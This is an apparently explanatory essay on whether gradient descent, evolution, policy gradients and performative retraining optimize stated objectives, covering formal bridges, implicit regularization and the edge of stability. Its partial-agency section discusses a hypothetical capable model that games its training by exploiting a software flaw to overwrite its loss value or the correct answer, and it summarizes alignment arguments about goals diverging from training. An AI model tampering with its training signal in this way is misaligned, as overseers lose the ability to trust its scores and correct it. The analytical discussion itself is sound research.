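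Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a chosen angle of the best one. The chance of falling within 30 degrees is one in six with two parameters, about one in 3,500 with ten, and about one in 10³¹ with a hundred. They call it unrealistic to come that close with more than 100 parameters.

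Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognize handwritten digits by trying 20 random changes at each step. It passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, which is modest for an easy task but far above the 10% that guessing would give. They explain that a random change doesn't need to be close to the gradient to help, because about half of all directions lower the loss in a network that has not yet learned anything. The updates in ordinary stochastic gradient descent also vary in direction. When they computed updates from different batches of four images, the most common angle between two updates was about 80 degrees.

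Blind search also has an advantage, since it needs only a score for each candidate network. Backpropagation requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, which rules out some network designs.

### How selection responds to a slope

No organism computes a gradient, but a population can move along one. The Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

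Δθ̄ = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w* Δθ).

θ is the trait, θ̄ is its average, and *w* is relative fitness, or how many offspring an individual leaves compared with the average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, θ), measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait also leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference in θ between parents and offspring, weighted by the number of offspring.

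Suppose half a population has θ = 0 and half has θ = 1, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. Selection raises the average θ from 0.5 to 0.6, because the second type now makes up 60% of the population. The covariance equals this increase, 0.1. If every offspring's θ were also 0.05 higher than its parent's, the last term would add 0.05. Blind mutation adds nothing on average, since it raises θ as often as it lowers it.

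Russell Lande's equation, from the 1970s, splits the effect of selection into two factors:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of average traits and W̄ is the population's mean fitness, so ∇ln W̄ is the direction of change in the average traits that would raise the logarithm of mean fitness fastest. G describes how much heritable variation there is in each trait and how the traits vary together. With one trait, G is just a variance. In the example above, the variance is 0.25 and the slope of fitness against the trait is 0.4, so their product is again 0.1.

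This has the same form as a step of gradient descent, with G in place of the step size. If fitness is e^(−L) for the two-parameter loss, the slope of log fitness at the origin is (6, −2). A population clustered closely around the origin, with a variance of 0.01 in each direction, moves by about (0.06, −0.02). If it varies only in y, it moves by about (0, −0.02), however much a higher x would raise fitness. Gradient descent would still change x, because it doesn't need existing variants.

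A population follows the slope of fitness because fitter variants reproduce more, which can be wasteful. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, note that in a standard model a new variant with a 1% fitness advantage has a 99% chance of dying out, and that mutations are usually poorly aligned with the directions of improvement. Their algorithm instead makes new variants by recombining existing ones. If earlier selection has stretched the population along a narrow ridge of high fitness, the new variants will tend to lie along the ridge too. This variation is not entirely blind, even though the algorithm never computes a slope.

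### Formal bridges and their assumptions

The simplest process connecting gradient descent with blind variation and selection involves a single network. A program makes a small random change to all the network's parameters, keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and otherwise undoes it. From the origin in the example, the program would keep the changes (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) and undo their opposites. The average movement over all four changes is (0.05, 0), which is downhill but about 18 degrees from the steepest direction.

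Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the average movement exactly follows the steepest direction if the changes come from a bell curve in every direction and are vanishingly small. In this strict version, the slope affects the movement's direction but not its speed. They also studied a version that accepts a rise in loss of ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU). Its average movement follows ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a change to one parameter.

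They tested the strict version on a network with 7,489 parameters that was learning a sine curve. Averaging 100 runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent. A single run takes a much less direct path. Their formulas imply that with *N* parameters, the random part of a typical step is about √(π*N*) times as long as the systematic part, or roughly 150 times for this network. The systematic part dominates only because it adds up over thousands of steps while the random parts largely cancel. The equivalence with gradient descent fails when the changes are larger.

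Kucharavy and colleagues replace the single trial with many and choose the best. They prove that the chosen change approaches the stochastic gradient descent step as the number of trials goes to infinity, if the steps are very small, the loss is locally smooth and the gradient isn't zero. The infinite number of trials is the hardest assumption to approximate in practice, because a random direction rarely comes near the gradient in a large network.

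Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the method of Whitelam and colleagues borrows its acceptance rule from physics, so biologists can learn nothing about evolution from it. Training usually reduces the step size over time, and under their formula this would require a rising "temperature" (a smaller β) or ever smaller mutations, neither of which has an obvious biological cause. Grimmer instead starts from population genetics and assumes that organisms reproduce asexually, that their fitness doesn't depend on other organisms' traits, and that mutations are blind and equally large in every direction.

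Suppose one such organism starts at the origin of the example, with fitness e^(−L) and a mutation variance of 0.01. The average of the next generation stays at (0, 0), because there was no variation for selection to act on, but the offspring have a variance of 0.01. The second generation has an average of (0.06, −0.02) and a variance of 0.02, and the third has an average of about (0.18, −0.06). The average moves faster as the population spreads out, because the variance acts as the step size.

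The calculation works only while the population is small compared with the curves of the fitness landscape. Grimmer therefore follows one randomly chosen part of it whenever it spreads too far. The random choice shifts the average, which is genetic drift, and the amount of drift has to satisfy

drift variance = mutation variance − change in the followed group's variance.

If the group's variance falls from 0.020 to 0.015 and the mutation variance is 0.01, the drift must have a variance of 0.015. Reducing the step size therefore adds noise. With noise of this form, stochastic gradient descent and many more elaborate methods faithfully simulate evolution. Engineers don't normally add this noise, so the result applies to a modified version of the training they run.

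Adam, one of the most widely used update rules, needs a further change. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and continues to move in that direction even where the slope is zero. A population can't do this, because without fitness differences it moves only by drift. In Grimmer's version, past gradients can only strengthen the response to a current slope. He also has to base Adam's scaling of each parameter on earlier gradients alone. The modified rule still solved a standard two-parameter test problem, but this is little evidence about how it would train a large network.

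Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers the most general bridge. The law is

Δθ = M**f** + **b** + **ξ**.

The force **f** is usually a slope. The metric M rescales it, as G does in Lande's equation. The bias **b** covers changes that don't come directly from the slope, such as momentum, and **ξ** is random noise. Frank fits natural selection, stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Bayesian updating into this form. He describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis.

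Grimmer calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts the parts of an algorithm without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce them. Frank also adds the noise without deriving it from genetic drift. The Adam optimizer illustrates the problem, since its momentum fits into Frank's **b**, yet no population of the kind Grimmer describes would move that way. Fitting the law is therefore weak evidence that a training method resembles evolution.

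### Evolution as an analogy for training

People who use evolution to forecast what training will produce are usually arguing about how the trained system will behave, not whether the training process itself pursues goals. Like Turner, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humans don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness, although evolution selected for it. He concludes that training a network on an exact loss won't by itself make the network pursue that loss in new surroundings. Nate Soares (2022) uses human evolution to argue that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

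Steven Byrnes had already argued against the analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code of a learning program, not to a trained network, and compares training to a brain's learning during a lifetime. The size of the human genome supports his comparison, because its roughly three billion letters are far too few to specify the brain's trillions of connections one by one.

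Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), adds that most of what each early human learned died with that person. Human abilities grew quickly once culture preserved such knowledge, and he argues that AI training has no similar loss to remove. Because modern people learned from different experiences than their ancestors did, Pope sees them as more like networks from a different training run, not as ancestral minds placed in new surroundings.

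The formal equivalences don't settle this dispute. In all of them, mutation changes a network's complete list of parameters, and no later stage corresponds to a brain's decades of learning. Byrnes and Pope could accept every theorem and still object that evolution adjusts genes, while gradient descent adjusts something more like the brain itself.

Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends less on the analogy than Soares's does. One example is enough to show that an optimizing process can produce something with goals different from those it was optimized for, and humans are a good example even if evolution differs from training in many ways. Soares's forecast that abilities will outpace good behaviour depends on why human abilities grew so fast, and Pope's objection is strong on that point. Neither side's argument requires evolution or gradient descent to have goals.

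### Slope, foresight and pursuit

A gradient contains information about points the program hasn't visited. The gradient at the origin, (−6, 2), shows that a tiny increase in x would lower the loss. Mutations occur without this information, which is a reason to call gradient descent less blind.

But the gradient describes how the loss changes only for tiny steps. A step size of 1.1 overshoots here, as it did with one parameter, raising the loss from 10 to 14.4, and gradient descent continues from the new point. The strict procedure of Whitelam and colleagues would have detected the higher loss and returned to the previous point. In this respect, gradient descent responds less to the results of its steps than selection does. It lacks Campbell's second ingredient as well as his first, since it doesn't produce a set of variants and keep the good ones. REINFORCE combines the two approaches, because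 it tries actions and then uses calculus to change the parameters.

Blind variation does better than gradient descent in Grimmer's maze. Fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors, drops to zero at the walls and is higher beyond a single exit. Gradient descent that starts in a corridor never moves, because the slope there is zero. A population spreads through the corridors by mutation, loses the mutants that hit the walls, and eventually reaches the exit. It gets there because it keeps producing variants, which go in every direction, including into the dead ends. It would spread in the same way if there were no exit, although someone watching might say that it was looking for the way out.

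Even if mutation and selection plainly have no aim, the equivalences don't show that gradient descent has none, because two things can follow the same path on average for different reasons. A hiker who wants to reach the valley and always takes the steepest way down also follows the slope. Frank's law applies to a colony of bacteria, but it also covers Bayesian updating, which a detective might use while trying to find a murderer, so fitting the law can't show that something has no goal.

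The equivalences weaken the argument that gradient descent must be more purposeful than evolution because it heads straight downhill while mutations scatter. The average of many scattered mutations can head in the same direction, so the difference in directness is mainly one of efficiency. Backpropagation finds in a few evaluations a direction that blind trials might need billions to find.

Some methods also adjust how they search. Covariance matrix adaptation, an evolution strategy, changes the shape of its random variations to favour directions that worked before, and Otwinowski and LaMont's algorithm strengthens or weakens selection to keep its population diverse. This is a small step towards changing the means when they fail. But a programmer chose in advance what each method could adjust and how, and neither method would replace a faulty scoring function.

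## Whether the stated loss is what training optimizes

A goal-pursuing agent must have a particular goal, and for a training run the obvious candidate is the loss that the developers wrote down. But real runs don't follow the path of steepest descent on that loss, and some common update rules don't follow steepest descent on any function.

### The loss that finite steps go down

With extremely small steps, gradient descent moves the parameters along a path called the gradient flow, which follows the steepest downhill direction at every point. Real steps are larger, and the slope changes along the way, so each step ends slightly off this path.

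Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out which function has a flow that stays closer to the real steps. With step size *h*, it is

L̃ = L + (*h*/4)‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes for all the parameters. The extra term penalizes steep places, although nobody wrote it into the program.

The term comes from comparing the two paths. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the slope changes. Following the flow for a time *h* moves the parameters by −*h*∇L + (*h*²/2)H∇L, plus smaller terms, whereas a gradient descent step moves them by −*h*∇L. Adding −(*h*/2)H∇L to the flow's velocity cancels the second-order difference, and this added velocity is the negative gradient of (*h*/4)‖∇L‖².

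For the loss L = θ²/2, the modified loss is θ²/2 + *h*θ²/4. Each path multiplies θ by a fixed number per step.

| Step size | Real step | Flow on L | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8187 | 0.8025 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.0821 | 0.0036 |

Barrett and Dherin prove that for a sufficiently smooth loss, the error after one step of size *h* is of order *h*² for the original flow and *h*³ for the modified one. So doubling a small step size multiplies the first error by about four and the second by about eight.

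The result applies to training that uses moderate step sizes and all the data at every step. In the last row of the table, the real step jumps over the minimum and lands further away, so the run diverges, while both flows predict rapid convergence. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that both flows stop at the minimum, so they can never cross it. The paper's own "principal flow" reproduces every row of the table exactly, but it needs complex numbers in the last one. The paper also points out that this flow can't always be written as the gradient of a real-valued loss.

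The penalty is zero wherever the slope is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. When there are many such minima, the penalty affects which one a run reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies two parameters. Suppose the loss is (1 − *ab*)²/2, which is zero whenever *ab* = 1, and training starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. With extremely small steps, *a*² + *b*² is 4.47 at the end of the run. It is 4.42 with a step size of 0.1 and 3.65 with a step size of 0.4. The larger steps lead to smaller parameters and a flatter part of the surface, although the loss is zero at all these endpoints.

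Barrett and Dherin found similar effects in networks that classify images. They also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which raised accuracy on new data. These results are good evidence that the hidden term affects what training produces, but the term has a different form in other kinds of training. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) describes each step as reducing the current batch's loss plus a penalty on the slope of that loss, so the function being minimized changes with every batch. Adam needs a separate analysis, which *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) carries out.

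### The edge of stability

For a loss of S*x*²/2, where S is the curvature, a gradient descent step of size *h* multiplies *x* by 1 − *h*S. If S is greater than 2/*h*, this multiplier is below −1, so *x* changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. Training on (θ − 3)² with a step size of 1.1 diverged because the curvature there is 2, which is greater than 2/1.1, or about 1.8.

The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how training usually still works after the sharpness reaches 2/*h*, where *h* is the step size, even though one might expect it to fail beyond that limit. In one run, an image network trained with a step size of 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to swing back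 and forth in the sharpest direction, and the loss went up. But the sharpness soon dropped below the limit, the swings shrank, and the loss came down again. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly. This regime is known as the edge of stability.

The explanation is that, at a distance *x* from the centre of the swing in the sharpest direction, the slope includes the extra term ½*x*²∇S, where S is now the sharpness. A step down this slope therefore also reduces the sharpness, more strongly when the swing is wide. High sharpness widens the swings, which then lower the sharpness. In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) says that gradient descent converges because it keeps the curvature small, not because the curvature was already small.

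This feedback holds the sharpness near 2/*h*, much as a thermostat holds a room near its set temperature. But nobody chose to regulate the sharpness, and because no line of the program computes it, it is not an objective under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicit representation.

To describe where training goes in the long run, Cohen and colleagues average out the swings. When only one direction has reached the limit, the average path, which they call the central flow, is

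dθ/d*t* = −*h*[∇L + ½σ²∇S].

σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Cohen and colleagues set it to the one value that keeps the sharpness from rising past 2/*h*. Suppose the steepest way down the loss is (1, 1), and the sharpness increases only with the second parameter, at a rate of 1. Then σ² is 2, the penalty cancels the second component, and the average path goes along (1, 0). The loss still falls, but half as fast as it would along (1, 1).

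The central flow is therefore descent on the stated loss, restricted to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/*h*. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along this flow. The loss measured during training is higher and more erratic because the actual parameters oscillate between the sides of a valley. On this account, full-batch training does reduce the stated loss over the long run, subject to a limit on sharpness set by the step size.

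But the proof is about the central flow, which Cohen and colleagues derived by informal reasoning. Their evidence that real runs follow the flow is experimental. The flow closely predicted the paths of several kinds of network, but it was less accurate with large step sizes, and some of its errors seemed more common with cross-entropy, the type of loss used for language models. Cohen and colleagues also found that Barrett and Dherin's modified loss slightly improved predictions before training reached the edge of stability, but failed once it did. According to Cohen's talk, random fluctuations in small-batch training hold the sharpness down before it reaches 2/*h*.

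### Updates that are not the gradient of anything

In all these cases, the parameters roughly descend some function. A rule with a single parameter always has such a function, because adding up the rule's updates across the parameter's range gives one that can be called a loss. It is therefore trivially true that a one-parameter rule has an objective. With two or more parameters, there may be no such function, so the claim can be false.

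For example, a rule that moves (*x*, *y*) in the direction (−*y*, *x*) circles the origin. It can't always be going downhill on some function, because each lap returns it to the same point, where the function has the same value. More generally, if an update is the gradient of a smooth function, its first component must change with *y* at the same rate as its second component changes with *x*. For the circling rule, these rates are −1 and 1, so it isn't the gradient of any smooth function.

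Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied this test to a common form of policy gradient. Many reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. The true gradient of the total discounted reward also multiplies the contribution of the decision at step *t* by γ^*t*, so later decisions count for less. Most implementations leave out γ^*t*. Nota and Thomas checked eight well-known algorithms in a software library, and all eight omitted it, though only one of the original papers mentioned this.

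*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* proves that for every discount factor γ below 1, there are tasks and policies for which the expected update of the usual policy gradient method is not the gradient of any differentiable function, even in a small region. In its example, the policy makes two decisions and earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly both times. The probability of each correct choice is the sigmoid of its own parameter. If the update were a gradient, the rate at which each parameter's update changes with the other parameter would be the same for both. When both parameters are 0 and γ is 0.5, the two rates are 0.031 and 0.063.

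However, the update in this example raises *pq*, the probability of success, at every step. It fails to be a gradient only because it adjusts the first decision too slowly relative to the second. Nota and Thomas note that an update can increase an objective without being its gradient. So a training process that fails the test may still have an objective in some sense.

In another, more damaging example of theirs, a policy must use the same probability *p* of choosing action A over action B at every step, and γ is 0, so each decision gets credit only for its immediate reward. At the first step, A earns 1 and B earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 and B earns 2, but A then leads to a reward of 100 and B to −100. The first step pushes the policy towards A with a strength of 2*p*(1 − *p*), but the second pushes it towards B with twice that strength. The policy therefore ends up choosing B every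 time, which gives the worst possible result whether or not later rewards are discounted.

Because this policy has only one parameter, its update does have an objective, −2*p*. A person who inferred the run's purpose from this hidden objective would conclude that it was meant to avoid A. It is more sensible to call the update a flawed approximation. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward.

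The theorem covers average updates computed under the current policy, for tasks that end. It doesn't cover methods that reuse old experience, rescale the gradient, or do gradient descent on a temporary loss built from a fixed batch of data. Nota and Thomas say that methods which omit the factor often work well, and that nobody knows exactly why.

Temporal-difference learning fails to follow a gradient for a different reason. Like Q-learning, it moves its estimate of each state's future reward towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It treats that target as fixed, even though the target includes one of its own estimates. Suppose a system moves from state A to B to C and back to A. The update for A depends on the estimate for B, but the update for B doesn't depend on the estimate for A, so the test fails.

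Yet the method can converge to definite values. If every step earns 1 and γ is 0.9, all three estimates approach 10, and the average update moves them closer to it. More generally, Nota and Thomas cite a guarantee that the basic version converges when the estimates are linear in fixed features, the data come from the policy being evaluated, and the features and step sizes meet standard conditions. It can diverge with networks whose estimates are not linear in fixed features.

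In one kind of self-supervised learning, engineers depart from the written objective on purpose. A network called an encoder turns two views of the same image, such as different crops, into lists of numbers. Another network, the predictor, predicts one list from the other, and the objective is to make the prediction error small. An encoder that gives the same output for every image can reach zero error while learning nothing. To prevent this, engineers either use a "stop-gradient", which treats the list to be predicted as a constant when computing the update, or produce that list with a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder.

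*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general neither method minimizes the written objective. It also proves that, for squared prediction error with a penalty on large parameters, the update is in general not the gradient of any smooth function. This assumes smooth networks whose last layer is linear and whose output isn't always zero. "In general" means that exceptions are possible for special data, but arbitrarily small changes to the data remove them.

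A small model shows how the stop-gradient does this. Let both views be the number 1, and let the encoder multiply by θ and the predictor by ψ, so that the error is (ψθ − θ)²/2. The test compares how fast the θ component of the gradient changes with ψ and how fast the ψ component changes with θ. For the ordinary gradient these rates are always equal, and at θ = 1 and ψ = 2 both are 2. If the program treats the second θ in the formula as a constant when computing the gradient, the rates become 3 and 2, so the result fails the test.

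Here, training succeeds only if it does not optimize the stated objective. Ponce and colleagues show that in the linear case, minimizing that objective without either method always makes the encoder useless. In their experiments on video, neither method appeared to have settled after 300,000 steps, although the network got better at recognizing actions for part of that time. The engineers want a useful encoder, and the written formula is only one part of a procedure that tends to produce one.

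### Natural selection and mean fitness

Biologists face a similar question about whether natural selection maximizes fitness. Those who say it does usually cite the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, the rate at which natural selection increases a population's mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation that offspring inherit through the separate effects of genes. Since a variance is never negative, the theorem seems to prove that fitness always rises.

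In the simplest case, selection does raise mean fitness. The earlier population, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2, has a variance in fitness of 0.04. If it reproduces asexually, one generation of selection raises its mean fitness from 1 to 1.04.

But the theorem describes only the change that selection causes directly, leaving out any change in the conditions that determine fitness. The omitted change can be larger, especially when an organism's success depends on what the others are doing. The two terms of the Price equation make a similar separation.

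The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example. Two individuals who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose individuals meet at random and leave offspring of their own type in proportion to their payoffs. When a fraction *x* of the population cooperates, defectors average 1 + 4*x*, always more than the cooperators' 3*x*. If a defector appears in a population of cooperators, defection spreads until almost everyone defects, and the mean payoff falls from 3 to about 1.

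When half the population cooperates, cooperators get an average payoff of 1.5, defectors get 3, and the overall mean is 2.25. In the next generation, only a third cooperate. If the average payoffs of the two types had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.25, to 2.5, as Fisher's theorem implies. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the mean by about 0.61, so overall it falls from 2.25 to 1.89.

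Selection favours the type that currently does better than its rivals, which can make the whole population worse off, as when defectors spread in a prisoner's dilemma. With only two types, one can always invent an objective that selection maximizes, such as the share of defectors. In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, there may be no such objective. Each type spreads at the expense of the one it beats, and in the standard model the population cycles, so no quantity can keep rising.

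In ordinary training on a fixed data set, the loss for a given set of parameters stays the same however training goes, though retraining a model on data it has influenced can change that. Adversarial training is more like evolution, because each network's loss depends on the other's current parameters. It is therefore safer to say that an ordinary training run minimizes its loss than that evolution maximizes a population's fitness.

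### A hidden objective or an approximate summary

One response to these findings is that training has a single objective, but developers have written down only part of it. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the missing part. They assume that a trained network minimizes the stated loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the two slopes must cancel, so the slope of the penalty can be calculated from the slope of the stated loss.

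Stopping training early can have the same effect as adding a mild penalty on large parameters to the loss. For example, ten steps of gradient descent on the loss (θ − 3)², with a learning rate of 0.1, take θ from 0 to about 2.68. The slope of the loss there is about −0.64, and the slope of the penalty 0.12θ² is about 0.64. These slopes cancel, so fully minimizing (θ − 3)² + 0.12θ² gives the same θ as stopping after ten steps.

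But if the run stops after five steps, the penalty has to be 0.49θ². If it starts at 6 and takes ten steps, it ends at 3.32, and the penalty has to be about −0.10θ², which amounts to a preference for large parameters. A penalty proportional to θ instead of θ² would fit each of these results equally well. The supposed preference depends on where the run started, when it stopped and the form of penalty the researcher chose.

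Rudoler and colleagues have a better test for real networks. A network has many parameters, so a penalty with only one adjustable number may fail to fit them. They also propose removing the feature of training under study, adding the estimated penalty to the loss, and checking whether retraining produces the same network. Their method recovers penalties they had built into training and the known effect of early stopping. They call the minimum "hypothetical" and say that even a successful retraining wouldn't necessarily mean the original run had used the penalty.

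There may also be several accurate functions for the same run. At the edge of stability, the central flow uses the stated loss with a limit on sharpness. *Edge Flow* (2026) instead models the centre of the swings as going down a symmetrized loss, the average of the losses at the two ends of a swing. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two consecutive positions. If *m* is their midpoint and *d* is half the distance from one to the other, the function is

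½[L(*m* + *d*) + L(*m* − *d*)] − ‖*d*‖²/*h*.

In one of their models, training moves the midpoint in the direction that lowers this function but changes the size of the swing in the direction that raises it. As in real runs, the swing grows when the curvature is above 2/*h* and shrinks when the curvature is below it. Regis and Chewi derive the central flow from the same function by averaging over a longer time. The function that training appears to optimize therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

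Changing the step size distinguishes the two interpretations. A hiker who likes gentle slopes will still like them when taking shorter strides, but halving the step size in gradient descent halves Barrett and Dherin's penalty and doubles the sharpness training can reach before becoming unstable. Engineers commonly reduce the step size during a run, so a hidden objective of this kind would keep changing. It would also be redundant as an explanation, because researchers derive it from the update rule and the stated loss.

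The evidence therefore favours treating "objective" as an approximate summary of what training does. For ordinary training on fixed data, the stated loss is a good summary, especially of the long-run trend, but it doesn't determine which of many low-loss networks a run will reach. For the stop-gradient methods, the stated loss can be a poor summary, and an engineer has to study the update itself to know where a run is heading.

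## Whether training changes the world to reach a lower loss

On a fixed data set, a training run can lower its loss only by changing the model. When a model's outputs affect the data it will learn from later, training can also lower the loss by making that data easier to predict. For example, a news service's recommender that is trained to predict clicks could become more accurate by predicting better, or by losing the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An agent that wanted only accuracy would use whichever method was easier. One can therefore test the claim that training aims at a low loss by checking whether it ever makes the data easier to predict.

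### Partial agency

Demski argues in *Partial Agency* that training usually ignores ways to lower the loss by changing the world. In his terms, a learner shows partial agency if its training improves the score through some causal routes and neglects others. In his main example, people whose belief doesn't match the facts normally change the belief, although changing the facts would also remove the mismatch.

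Suppose a slightly wrong answer on Monday adds 0.1 to Monday's loss but makes Tuesday's question so easy that it lowers Tuesday's loss by 1. Gradient descent computes Monday's update from Monday's loss alone, so it weakens whatever in the network caused the wrong answer. Tuesday's update strengthens the parts that gave Tuesday's correct answer, which may have had nothing to do with Monday's. Demski compares these parts to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it. The tendency to manipulate is weakened a little each time, and the later gain does not specifically reinforce it. It can survive if the same parts of the network happen to produce both answers, but Demski considers this fragile.

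Hubinger calls this pattern myopia because the learner improves each answer at the expense of the total. Reinforcement learning is less myopic because it credits an action with later rewards in the same episode. But if a hard pull by the drawer-opening robot loosens the drawer for the next attempt, and nobody resets it, training credits the next attempt's reward to the movements made in that attempt and not to the earlier pull.

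Demski suspects that learning produces partial agency by default, because a learner has to face roughly the same situation many times and receive feedback each time. He presents this as a rough intuition and says the concept of partial agency is probably confused.

### The objection from capable models

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objected that a trained model could still lower the loss by routes that its training ignores. Training might produce a model whose own goal is a low number in the memory cell that stores the loss. Such a model would give good answers as long as doing so kept the number low. If it became capable enough to exploit a flaw in the software that processes its answers, it might instead overwrite the number or the correct answer.

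Another reader thought this unlikely and expected training to produce simpler goals. The counter-argument is that a model with a simpler goal wouldn't score as well, given diverse enough data and long enough training. Demski accepts that his argument doesn't rule out models that run their own searches. In such a model, all the credit goes to one coherent structure, and parasites can't easily benefit from a plan they have no information about. The argument is therefore weakest for the most capable models.

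None of this gives the update rule itself a tendency to search for ways to tamper. If a model overwrote the correct answer with its own, the gradient computed from the altered answer would be zero, so gradient descent would leave the model unchanged and the tampering uncorrected.

A model that wanted to exploit its influence over its training data would also have to notice that influence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B predicts more confidently when reading its own text than when reading text from four other models. The base version, which hasn't been instruction-tuned, shows almost no difference. This suggests that instruction tuning can teach a model to recognize its own output, at least implicitly. The experiment doesn't show that any model uses this ability to influence its training data.

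### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. D(θ) stands for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

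PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

θ affects this risk both through the predictions and through the data. Ordinary retraining takes account only of the predictions. It collects data under the current model θₜ, then finds the parameters with the lowest loss on those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

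For example, suppose a website publishes a forecast θ of a product's sales. A high forecast attracts buyers but makes sales more erratic, so average sales are 1 + 0.5θ and their variance is 1 + θ². The average squared-error loss is the variance plus the squared gap between the forecast and average sales. Retraining sets each new forecast to the average sales under the previous forecast. Starting from 0, retraining produces the forecasts in the first four rows of the table and approaches the one in the fifth.

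| Published forecast | Average sales | Error once buyers respond | Error on the same data after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 3.31 | 3.25 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 4.08 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Each round of retraining lowers the error on the data already collected, but the error on the next data is higher than before. The process settles at θ = 2, where the forecast equals average sales and the expected error is 5.

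The performative risk is (1 − 0.5θ)² + 1 + θ², which has its minimum of 1.8 at θ = 0.4. A process that steered sales to make them predictable would publish 0.4, even though average sales would then be 1.2, because a low forecast keeps sales steady. If the variance stayed at 1 regardless of the forecast, a forecast of 2 would be both stable and optimal.

With the data held fixed, the slope of the expected error is θ − 2, while the slope of the performative risk is 2.5θ − 1. At θ = 0.4, the performative risk has a slope of zero but the fixed-data error has a slope of −1.6, so gradient descent on the latest data would raise the forecast and move it away from the value with the lowest error. The slopes differ because the forecast affects sales. Retraining leaves out this effect, much as a stop-gradient leaves out part of a formula, which makes it the simplest form of partial agency.

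Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that in other cases, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. If the variance in the example were 10 − (θ − 2)², retraining from 0 would still settle at 2, which would then have a higher risk than any other forecast between 0 and 4.

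A model's predictions can be accurate even when they influence the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape their data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The forecast of 2 is a simple, related case, because it is right on average about sales it helped to cause.

The website could find the lower error without any foresight by changing how it compares forecasts. On data collected under a forecast of 2, the error is 5 for a forecast of 2 and 5.01 for a forecast of 1.9. But if the website publishes 1.9 and measures the error after buyers respond, the error is 4.61. By repeatedly publishing a nearby forecast and keeping whichever had the lower error after buyers responded, the website would gradually lower its forecast to 0.4.

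### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether real learning algorithms behave like the retraining or like the trial-and-error procedure. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such changes is *present* if they would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to act on it more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it does act on it more often than by chance. This is a weaker sense of "pursue" than directing one's behaviour at an outcome.

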